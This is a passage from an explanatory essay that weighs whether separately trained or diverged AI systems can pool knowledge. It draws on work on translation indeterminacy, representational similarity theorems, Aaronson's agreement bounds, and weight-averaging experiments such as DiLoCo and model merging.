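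The effort of communicating through language also depends on how long the two systems have been talking. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) considers how people might come to understand AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI. Grandmasters can discuss a game briefly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed over many games and discussions. The paper proposes that people coin new words for the concepts that machines use. Two AIs could do the same with each other, so that an idea that took pages to explain the first time would take one word afterwards. A pair that worked together every day might soon communicate with much less effort than a pair that had just met.

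Ambiguity would be harder to remove because, according to Jilk, words have no sharp boundaries and their meaning depends on context. But some of the slowness of language may help. Wolfram points out in his historical notes that human languages are substantially redundant, which may let people correct errors and ignore differences between speakers. An exact copy of an activation pattern doesn't have this tolerance. A receiver with a different code could misread it with no sign of the error in the pattern itself.

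Griffiths mentions a proposal that language is made of small parts that combine into larger meanings because people have limited time to pass knowledge from one brain to another. He thinks machines would face this pressure only if they had to be separate, "encapsulated" agents. The speed of light is one reason they might have to be.

### Minds too fast to stay in touch

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from around 2011, Jacob Cannell describes how minds could grow apart simply by thinking fast. Electronic circuits are more than a million times faster than neurons, so Cannell imagines a brain-like AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and gets through a year of thought in about thirty seconds. If a signal takes a tenth of a second to reach a distant computer, then for this AI the wait lasts

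0.1 seconds × 1,000,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

For an AI that experiences a million seconds in each second of real time, a connection that carries a gigabyte a second delivers only a kilobyte per experienced second. Such an AI can hold a real-time conversation only within the same building or local network.

Cannell thinks cultures diverge when messages are slow relative to thought. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times as long as a neuron's cycle of about a millisecond. New ideas arose locally faster than they could spread, and languages split. Today a signal crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, only a few hundred cycles, and cultures seem to be converging. If minds ran a million times faster, the delay would again be roughly 100 million cycles, which Cannell compares to the time before the telegraph. Cannell puts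 the divergence of the Indo-European languages from their common ancestor at five to six thousand years, and these faster minds would live through six thousand years in just over two days.

This argument applies even to identical copies, since copies that can't exchange updates often enough will drift apart. Large transfers also become much less attractive than short ones. The 40 seconds needed to send a trillion weights over a fast link would last 15 months for such a mind. The 100,000-word handbook takes only a few millionths of a second to send, or a few seconds of the mind's own time, plus the 28-hour delay. Very fast minds might therefore face much the same pressure towards compact messages that may have shaped human language. Cannell makes a similar point about a mind running a billion times faster than a person, and says that sending a whole mind across the Atlantic would take hundreds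 of thousands of subjective years. But ten seconds of transmission would be about 300 years for a mind that fast.

Readers of the essay objected that Cannell treated these minds too much like impatient people. They argued that an AI whose goals depend on staying in touch could wait as long as necessary, or run more slowly. One reader offered some support for Cannell's view from electronic markets, where prices change so fast that trading machines more than a few kilometres apart can't usefully coordinate. But slow messages don't always stop people from understanding each other. English speakers in Britain and North America spent more than two centuries with weeks between letters, and they could still understand one another.

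Language models today also run far below the million-fold speedup. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about thirty times faster than human speech, so a delay of a tenth of a second is equivalent to three seconds for a person. That could slow down averaging after every training step, but it would hardly cause the models to develop separate cultures. Cannell's argument matters most for much faster minds that are far apart and have some reason not to wait.

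### Whether standards would solve the problem

Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken an early stage of the technology for a permanent condition. New technologies often start with many designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, but most disappear as people learn what works and the advantages of compatibility take hold. Hanson said that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than making real systems, while commercial developers tried much harder to match standards. He also thought that AI would need a vast amount of content, so groups that shared it would beat loners who started from scratch.

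This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's point about different designs than to the apple example. Even if every developer adopts the same design, two models that start from different random weights can learn different codes. A standard can specify how many numbers a model uses to represent a word, but training determines what those numbers mean.

A reader of Hanson's post added that the receiver would have to check raw cognitive content for malicious tricks planted by a clever adversary. Even a perfect converter would not remove this problem. Rival superintelligences might therefore prefer to exchange explanations they could examine, even if a faster method were available.

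Fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviewed whose predictions in the debate had held up. It calls Hanson "the clear winner" on trading cognitive content. Most developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. Engineers routinely reused one network's learned encodings for other tasks. They could adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty, and average the weights of two separately fine-tuned image generators to get a sensible blend. The retrospective acknowledges that AIs weren't yet enough like agents to exchange content themselves, but says that people were doing it for them all the time.

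Hanson was right that designs would converge. The other examples are weaker evidence about separate minds. When engineers build a new system on an existing network's encodings, the new system learns those encodings from the start. The two image generators were copies of the same model that had since diverged. Adapting a language model to images comes closest to what Yudkowsky doubted, since the two sides may have learned separately, but connecting them requires training. None of these examples shows two independently trained systems pooling what each had learned about the same subject.

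Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* said they would have given this point to Yudkowsky. One thought it seemed "approximately impossible" for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs, and that averaging weights worked only for image generators. Another replied that averaging also worked for language models if they shared their starting weights and early training. The first commenter accepted this but called the condition a huge obstacle, since it would rule out most pairs of large language models. The commenters largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about which systems the prediction covered. The evidence favoured Hanson on copies of a model that had diverged, but there was still little evidence about independently trained models.

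### One network taught X and another taught Y

One commenter proposed a more direct test. One network would be trained on text that mentions fact X but never fact Y, and another on text that mentions Y but never X. Someone would then try to share the knowledge between them so that the result has both facts. The commenter thought this could not be done easily.

Others were more hopeful. One asked whether someone could connect a model that knew only English to a model that knew only Japanese, and get a translator for less than 1% of the computing power used to train the originals. Researchers had already connected an image network to a language model using only a linear map like M above, leaving both unchanged. A sceptic first said that two language models couldn't work together without massive computing, then withdrew that as too strong, but still expected that training something new would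 work better for the same money. Another participant suggested that people hadn't tried harder to connect language models because most of the models had learned from the same text, and so would gain little from being connected.

A test of whether one network can easily pass a fact X to another needs tighter rules before it can settle much. If the first network writes down X and the second trains on the sentence, they have used language. If both networks started from the same weights, an engineer can try averaging them and test whether the merged network keeps both sets of facts. The hardest version uses independently trained networks and allows no words. "Easily" should then mean with less computation than it would take to train the second network on the documents that taught the first one X.

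The test should also check whether the joined network can use the facts together. Suppose X is that a certain steel turns brittle in the cold, and Y is that engineers built a certain bridge from it. A network that had combined the two would predict that the bridge is at risk in winter. The joined network should be compared with a single network trained on both facts, because Shi found that models often fail to combine newly trained facts with what they already know. If the joined network did no worse than the single one, its two halves' separate histories would not explain its failures.

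### Evidence for and against each step

The X-and-Y test mainly concerns whether internal data can pass between learners. The other steps need tests of their own.

| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each learner makes its own categories | Learners with the same data but different designs or goals keep sorting the same items differently | Learners of many designs arrive at the same groupings, including ones that nobody labelled for them |
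| Different experience makes different categories | Copies trained on different work disagree more and more about how to sort new examples | Copies still agree after long separate training on very different work |
| Internal data mean nothing to a learner with other categories | Converters fail outside the examples used to build them, or cost as much as relearning | A cheap converter lets one system use another's activations on subjects that those examples did not cover |
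| They need a shared language | Systems that can also exchange recordings or internal data learn no more from each other than systems limited to language | Systems learn more quickly or accurately from each other without language |
| Language is slow and ambiguous | Explanations stay long, and misunderstandings persist, however long two systems work together | Messages get shorter and errors rarer as the systems develop a shared vocabulary |

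Tests of the first two steps are easy to misread. If today's language models have similar categories, each model may have arrived at them separately because the categories reflect the world, or the models may have picked them up from the same human text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare systems trained on different sources, such as one trained only on images and another only on text.

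## What theory says about translating between two minds

People with no common language face a version of this problem. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine used their case to argue that translation never has a single right answer. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and guesses that it means "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist points at things and asks "gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, this evidence fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts.

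Asking more questions doesn't settle what "gavagai" means. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to suggest that the word means a whole rabbit. But the linguist also had to translate "is the same as", and if that phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes is also consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals for a whole language, "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another" (quoted in Pagin 1995).

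Quine meant that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translation manuals would still differ after we had settled on a complete physical theory of the world.

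Quine's linguist can only watch and listen, whereas an engineer can record every activation in an AI system. On Quine's view, this would not help. In a passage that appears in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he held that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has an answer only so far as speech dispositions settle it. However, Yoes argues that the result depends on Quine's behaviourist theory of language, which may not be the only possible one. Without that theory, the engineer's records count as evidence. If the activations for "gavagai" feed into a count that goes up by one per animal, and not by one per ear and foot, that favours translating the word as "rabbit". A Quinean could answer that calling those activations a count is already a translation.

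This dispute matters less for sharing knowledge than it seems to, because the rival manuals all fit everything the speakers would say in any situation. An AI that consistently took "rabbit" to mean "rabbit part" would still find the rabbits. But Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, points out that although each rival manual works alone, a combination of two generally fails. By analogy, two separately built converters between the same pair of AI systems might each work, but switching from one to the other partway through a message might garble it. Bostrom found no good argument for or against Quine's thesis, and thought the indeterminacy was a matter of degree and probably not large.

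### Whether a language could be untranslatable

Quine's difficulty is that there are too many good translations, whereas the strongest version of the case for divergence would require that there be none. Davidson (1973) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into our own.

People who believe that some languages can't be translated into ours usually say that each one organises the world, or fits experience, in its own way. Davidson replies to the first idea that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in the world, and we can describe its arrangement as different only if we can pick out those things too. He replies to the second idea that a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply a set of true sentences, so an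 alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we have no grasp of truth that would allow this, because to explain what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true, we have to state the condition in our own language, by saying that snow is white.

Davidson then considers languages that are only partly translatable. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend, who can see it well, says "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have made a mistake, but more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out by assuming that the two of you agree about nearly everything else. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and argues that nobody can begin to interpret a speaker without it.

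The hospital and warehouse instances could handle "late" in the same way. If the warehouse instance calls a delivery late when it came a day early, the hospital instance can suppose that the warehouse instance has made an error or that it uses the word differently. The second is more plausible because the warehouse instance is right about most other things, and a few more examples should show the hospital instance what the word means there. Davidson adds that no principle can always tell us whether such a difference lies in beliefs or in concepts. If so, having different concepts and having learned different things are not cleanly separate explanations for a failure to understand.

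Translation could still be slow. Davidson accepts that a word in one language may have no equivalent in another, and an explanation could run to a thousand pages and still count as a translation. He also sets aside cases in which translation works in only one direction. For example, a superintelligent successor might be able to express everything its predecessor knew, while the predecessor could not understand the successor.

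His argument also links having concepts to having a language. A network that reliably predicts which suppliers will fail has learned something about the world, and anyone can check its predictions without translating anything. So a superintelligent system could hold much of its knowledge in a form the argument does not cover.

### What wrong expectations cost

Information theory measures one kind of mismatch by the average number of extra bits that messages need when their code assumes the wrong probabilities. Suppose the warehouse instance sends one of four reports about each delivery. An efficient code gives common reports short codewords, and the ideal length for a report with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. The instance could use a code that fits how often each report now occurs, or an older code designed for a supplier that usually failed to deliver.

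| Report | True probability | Matched code | Probability assumed by the old code | Old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 110 |
| Late | 1/4 | 10 | 1/8 | 111 |
| Wrong goods | 1/8 | 110 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Nothing arrived | 1/8 | 111 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average length of a report is then:

matched code: ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits

old code: ½·3 + ¼·3 + ⅛·2 + ⅛·1 = 2.625 bits

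The first figure is the entropy of the reports, the lowest average that any such code can reach. The extra 0.875 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true probabilities p and the assumed probabilities q. In general:

expected length = Σ p·log₂(1/p) + Σ p·log₂(p/q)

When a language model learns from data that another model of its kind produced, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly this divergence, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*.

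Here, badly wrong expectations made messages 50% longer, which is hardly enough to make communication slow. Even a report assigned a one-in-a-million probability under the code needs only 20 bits, or about half a second of speech at 39 bits a second. The two instances could also count the reports as they arrive and keep revising the code to match the observed frequencies.

But the formula assumes that both sides use the same code and that every possible message is already on the list. If the warehouse instance sends reports in the matched code and the hospital instance reads them with the old one, all four come out wrong. For example, "on time" becomes "nothing arrived", and no error appears in the bits. A new category, such as a punctual delivery from a supplier that is about to fail, has no codeword, so q in the formula is zero and the number of bits needed is infinite. A system that keeps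 forming new categories would have to explain each one in terms that the other side already had.

### Concepts that other models must contain

Whether such an explanation can succeed depends on what the two systems' concepts have in common. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct its concept. They start from the problem, which they trace to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still work quite differently inside.

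Their agents, Alice and Bob, each explain what they observe with hidden variables, quantities that they infer instead of observing directly. The temperature of a gas is one example. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Alice's hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once Alice knows Λ, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
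2. Redundancy: she could work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two well-separated regions of a container, Alice can estimate the temperature from either region alone. Once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also meets the mediation condition. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because otherwise the two parts would still be related once his variable was taken into account. Alice's variable can be read from either part, so it belongs to that shared information. They also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his hidden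 variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each.

If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's. Quine's linguist still couldn't use this to determine whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts. But "there is a rabbit here" and "there are undetached rabbit parts here" are true in the same situations, so an agent that confuses them loses no information about what it will observe.

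Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the mediation error is zero, so someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

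The warehouse instance's feel for failing suppliers may or may not qualify. If either half of a supplier's delivery record is enough alone to see the trouble, the concept is roughly redundant. If the instance needs the whole record, the theory doesn't guarantee that another learner's concepts contain this one.

A superintelligent system would probably violate the assumption that the two agents make the same predictions, since it would predict some things better than its predecessor. The predecessor's concepts could still survive where it was right, as Newton's physics survives within general relativity. But the theorem is less useful for translating the successor's new knowledge, because new knowledge usually changes predictions. Natural latents are better suited to providing a shared vocabulary that the successor could use to begin explaining what it knows.

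Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents must still establish that vocabulary by finding out which words refer to which variables, perhaps by looking at the same things together, as in Yudkowsky's apple example. Even if Bob's variable determines Alice's, the proof puts no limit on how much computation it takes to calculate hers from his.

### When equal predictions force matching codes

Other results concern the lists of numbers inside neural networks. The simplest converter between two systems is a fixed table that turns one system's list into the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that such a table must exist under some conditions.

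Just before a language model predicts the next token, it represents the text so far, x, as a list of d numbers, f(x). It also has a list g(y) for every token y that could come next. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score for y, then turns the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens, this gives:

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

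If a second model always gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Taking d suitable pairs of tokens gives d equations, which are enough to solve for the second model's list of d numbers. The solution is f′(x) = M · f(x), where M is the same for every text. An engineer could calculate M from the two models' token lists without running either model on any examples.

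The proof requires the token lists to be varied enough for the d equations to be independent. A model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily meets this condition because it chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer numbers in each list. The two networks can have different numbers of layers and quite different designs. This supports optimism about sharing, since very different learners could end up with codes related by a simple table.

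Independently trained models never make exactly the same predictions, however, and near agreement guarantees much less than exact agreement. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct two models whose predictions are as close as one likes in KL divergence, but whose representations no linear map can match. The construction relies on confident predictions. If a model is almost certain that a picture shows a cat, the way its representations arrange "chair" and "spaceship" hardly affects its predictions, because both have probabilities near zero. Two models can therefore arrange the unlikely answers very differently and still predict almost the same things. As the researchers made one pair of models more confident, the divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of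 linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

They also found a milder case in ordinary training, when they trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed its representations of trucks between those of cars and ships, and the other between those of cars and horses. The two networks made about equally good predictions, but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. The researchers had limited each representation to two numbers, which leaves little room for ten classes, so this result may be weak evidence about large models. In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Real networks are also often more alike than these theorems require.

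In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues show that comparing the models' scores, before they become probabilities, gives a better guarantee. If the scores are close enough on average, the representations must be close to linearly related. Closeness in KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if neither model ever assigns any answer a probability below some floor τ:

(average squared difference in scores) ≤ (4·(log τ)² / τ) · (KL divergence)

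For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, since the probabilities must add up to one. The divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million, so the guarantee is useless unless the predictions are almost identical. This matters for distillation, which usually trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. In the researchers' experiments with images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a simple linear test could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept more of these concepts.

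So two AI systems can give nearly the same answers even when no linear converter can translate between them. A more complicated converter might still work, as a nonlinear one does in the constructed example. The theorems also assume that both models choose from the same set of tokens and use lists of the same length, and they cover only the last representation before the output. They would not apply to a superintelligent successor that was larger than its predecessor or produced anything other than the same tokens.

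### How long two reasoners have to talk

Two systems may sometimes need to agree on only one number, such as the chance that a supplier will fail this year, rather than share everything they know. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann considered two honest, perfectly rational people with a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they learned different things. He proved that if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

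To reach that point, they can take turns announcing their estimates and revising them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to find that this conversation could take absurdly long. Instead, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two such reasoners will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δ·ε²) messages.

The two minds need at most 64 messages to have a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, and at most 8,000 to have a 95% chance of agreeing to within 5 points. Neither limit changes if each mind has read a million books instead of one page.

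The proof measures how informative an agent's estimates are by squaring them and averaging over every way the world might be. This average cannot exceed 1, because the estimates are probabilities. The agents take turns speaking, and as long as they still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, the listener's average after each message is more than δε² higher than the speaker's was. The average can therefore rise at most 1/(δε²) times, regardless of how much evidence either agent holds.

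Aaronson showed that each message can be two bits long, enough to say whether the sender's estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would expect. With messages this short, the number needed still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but with a larger constant.

However, agreeing is much easier than combining knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one fair coin, and want to know whether exactly one of the two landed heads. Each puts the chance at 50%, so they already agree. Yet if either told the other how their coin landed, the other would know the answer. Aaronson makes the general point that if Alice and Bob each hold n bits, they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to approximate a random function of all of them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that two agents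 agree on will be approximately correct.

Later work has found limits on how useful agreement is for making decisions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best. They can exchange arbitrarily many bits even when a problem needs little communication, and the usefulness of their eventual agreement falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

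The number of turns could also matter more than the number of bits. One of Cannell's fast minds would wait 28 subjective hours for each distant message, so a 64-message conversation would last about two and a half subjective months. Aaronson found cases where a different procedure needs only two messages while the standard exchange needs many more, but did not show that such a shortcut always exists.

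Separate AI systems are most likely to violate the assumption of a common prior. Aaronson notes that when people have different priors, one can try to trace the difference back to some earlier experience, and before that to a time when they agreed. For humans, this search may lead back to their genes. For diverged copies of a model, it ends when the developer copied the file, so they are the closest thing in practice to two reasoners with a common prior. They are still imperfect reasoners, since gradient steps only roughly resemble rational updating. Independently trained models have no shared starting point of this kind. Rivals might also lie, which the proof does not allow for.

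Even a superintelligence would find it hard to do the reasoning exactly. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners. The number of steps it takes does not grow with how much the agents know, but it does grow exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the easy target of a three-in-four chance (δ = 1/4) of agreeing to within 25 points (ε = 1/4), that figure is 262,144, and no computer could come close to running a number of steps exponential in it. Aaronson called the procedure impractical, though he expected that others could improve it considerably.

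## Experiments that average the weights of separately trained copies

Ordinary large-scale training pools what many machines learn by averaging their gradients at every step. Hinton bases his argument for fast sharing on this procedure, but the procedure keeps the copies identical, so it can't show what happens once they have learned different things. Researchers have let copies train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and have merged copies that exchanged nothing during training.

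### How long copies can train apart

Federated learning is one version of the idea. Several organisations train copies of one model on data that they can't share with each other. In federated averaging, a method from 2016, each client trains its copy alone for a while and sends the changes to a server, which averages them and returns the result. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the goal as minimising a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

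F(w) = p₁·f₁(w) + p₂·f₂(w) + … + p_N·f_N(w), where the p's add up to 1

Averaging is harder when clients have very different data, as they often do. Suppose a model has a single weight w. The hospital's loss is w², which is lowest at 0, and the warehouse's is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their average is lowest at w = 0.9, because the warehouse's loss rises nine times as steeply. Copies that average after every small step will settle at 0.9. But if each copy trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is 0.5, and the average loss there is 1.25 instead of 0.45. Further rounds don't help, since each copy returns to its own best value before the next exchange. Engineers call this problem client drift. It would not arise here if both clients had the same best value, however long the copies trained between exchanges.

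Federated averaging also makes a model less likely to memorise its training data. According to *Mitigating Unintended Memorization*, an earlier small-scale study found this effect especially strong when the clients' data differed. This is useful when the data are private medical records, but a drawback when the aim is to share knowledge, because a fact that only one client has seen is one the others lack.

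DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, adapts federated averaging to training large language models across several data centres. M copies start from the same weights w. Each takes H steps on its own share of the data, which brings the copies to weights w₁ to w_M. The system then averages how far they moved:

Δ = [(w − w₁) + (w − w₂) + … + (w − w_M)] / M

Subtracting Δ from w would give the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, so the shared weights keep moving partly in the direction of earlier updates. In the original experiments, this worked much better than plain averaging.

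*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo, with copies that exchanged weights every 30 steps, to ordinary training on the same amount of text. The table gives the change in loss, so a positive number means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Model size (weights) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
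| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These increases in loss are small. Charles and colleagues found that in ordinary training, loss is proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.095. By that rule, making a model 11% smaller would raise its loss by about 1.1%.

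DiLoCo also beat ordinary training with only one copy, which has no other copy to exchange with, so the momentum step must be responsible for at least some of the gain. The negative numbers therefore don't show that copies learn better apart. Comparing several copies with one, all using DiLoCo, is a fairer way to measure how much separation hurts learning. At 10 billion weights, one copy and two copies reached the same loss, and four copies did about 0.5% worse.

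The researchers also varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300. DiLoCo did worst when it exchanged after every step. With longer gaps, loss rose gradually as exchanges became rarer, and it rose more slowly in larger models. In a simulation of training a 405-billion-weight model, keeping the processors busy half the time required a connection of 126.5 gigabits a second with ordinary training, but 0.7 gigabits a second with an exchange every 300 steps. Each step of that model would take about 26 seconds, so its copies would work alone for a little over two hours between exchanges. The researchers measured loss only on much smaller models.

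*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes an even looser procedure, in which the copies never all have the same weights. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges a different one at each step, and a copy that breaks down doesn't hold up the rest. Eight copies of a 5-billion-weight model scored an average of 69.8 on tests of text, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the new system spent 88% of its time on useful work and ordinary training spent 58%, with almost no difference in test scores.

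The largest of these experiments ran over the public internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-weight model with at least 70 participants, who could join and leave freely. About 17 contributed to a typical round. Each took 30 training steps in 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. Participants added the unsent changes to their next update. The selection and rounding made each message 146 times smaller. Since participants also sent only one message every 30 steps, each sent about 4,400 times less data than it would have by sending full gradients at every step. An exchange took 70 seconds, while INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run, needed more than eight minutes per exchange for a model one-seventh the size.

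Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as much text. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 to 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 to 84.3). The two models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet did no obvious harm.

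These experiments are limited evidence about the hospital and warehouse instances. First, the copies spent only minutes or hours apart. At Covenant-72B's pace, a month apart would be about 65,000 steps instead of 30. Second, the copies in each run read different parts of the same body of data, so they learned much the same thing and client drift was mild. Third, the researchers measured general loss and test scores, which would hardly change if averaging erased a fact that only one copy had seen.

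Letting anyone take part adds another obstacle to passing on rare lessons. Lidin and colleagues had to guard against saboteurs and freeloaders, so they tested contributions on samples of text and scaled them to keep any one participant from dominating the average. The same safeguards would limit the influence of a copy that had learned something unusual and important.

### Why unrelated networks do not average

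All of these copies started from the same weights. Without a common start, averaging two networks that give identical outputs can produce one that works badly. This can happen even in a network with one input x and two units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products.

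| Network | Input weights | Output weights | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x |
| Second: the same units, swapped | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) = x |
| Average of the two | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks return whatever number they receive, but the network made by averaging their weights always returns zero. The order of a network's units doesn't affect what it computes, so training doesn't favor any particular order. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly have corresponding units in different places.

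Researchers test whether two sets of weights are compatible by checking every mixture of them, not just the average:

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B, for t from 0 to 1

If the loss stays about as low along this line as it is at the two ends, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Any rise in loss between the ends is called a barrier. In the example above, the mixed network computes (1 − 2t)²·x, which is zero at the halfway point and x at both ends.

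*Mode Combinability* (2023) recounts that Frankle and colleagues demonstrated linear mode connectivity in 2020 for networks trained from the same starting weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that networks without a shared start typically lack this connectivity unless someone first accounts for the different sets of weights that can represent the same network. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the order of the units was the only real obstacle.

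*Git Re-Basin* (2022) tested this. Its algorithms match the units of one network to those of the other, then reorder the second network's units to line up with the first's. In the two-unit example, this would swap the units back and make the networks identical. The method connected large image classifiers with no barrier and ran in seconds to minutes.

However, the method needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, as *BUMP* (2026) notes, and it failed on narrow ones. Width probably helps because having more units to choose from makes a close match more likely. The researchers concluded that separately trained networks differ in more than the order of their units, and suggested that more general linear relationships connect their internals.

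Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, also allow changes other than reordering that leave every output the same. For example, an engineer can rotate the list of numbers that one layer passes on and adjust the next layer to undo the rotation. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched over reorderings, rotations and other reversible changes. They found the first lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained transformers that process images.

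This counts against the view that independently trained language models can never be averaged. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a low barrier means only that the average performs about as well as the two originals, not that it retains everything each of them learned.

### Combining copies after separate training

Developers usually avoid the alignment problem by merging models that have a common ancestor. The simplest method is a model soup, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that the fine-tuned versions lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss is low, and their average is closer to the centre. Averaging therefore smooths out the quirks of individual training runs.

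A lesson that only one copy learned can look just like a quirk. The same paper found that merging successive versions of one model trained on one task after another consistently worked better than merging models trained on the tasks in parallel. On this evidence, the company might do better to send one instance to the hospital and then to the warehouse, and merge its weights from before and after the move. But that would take two months instead of one and lose much of the benefit of having copies.

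For copies that have learned different jobs, engineers often work with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a copy's weights and the weights w₀ that it started from:

τᵢ = wᵢ − w₀

merged w = w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_K τ_K

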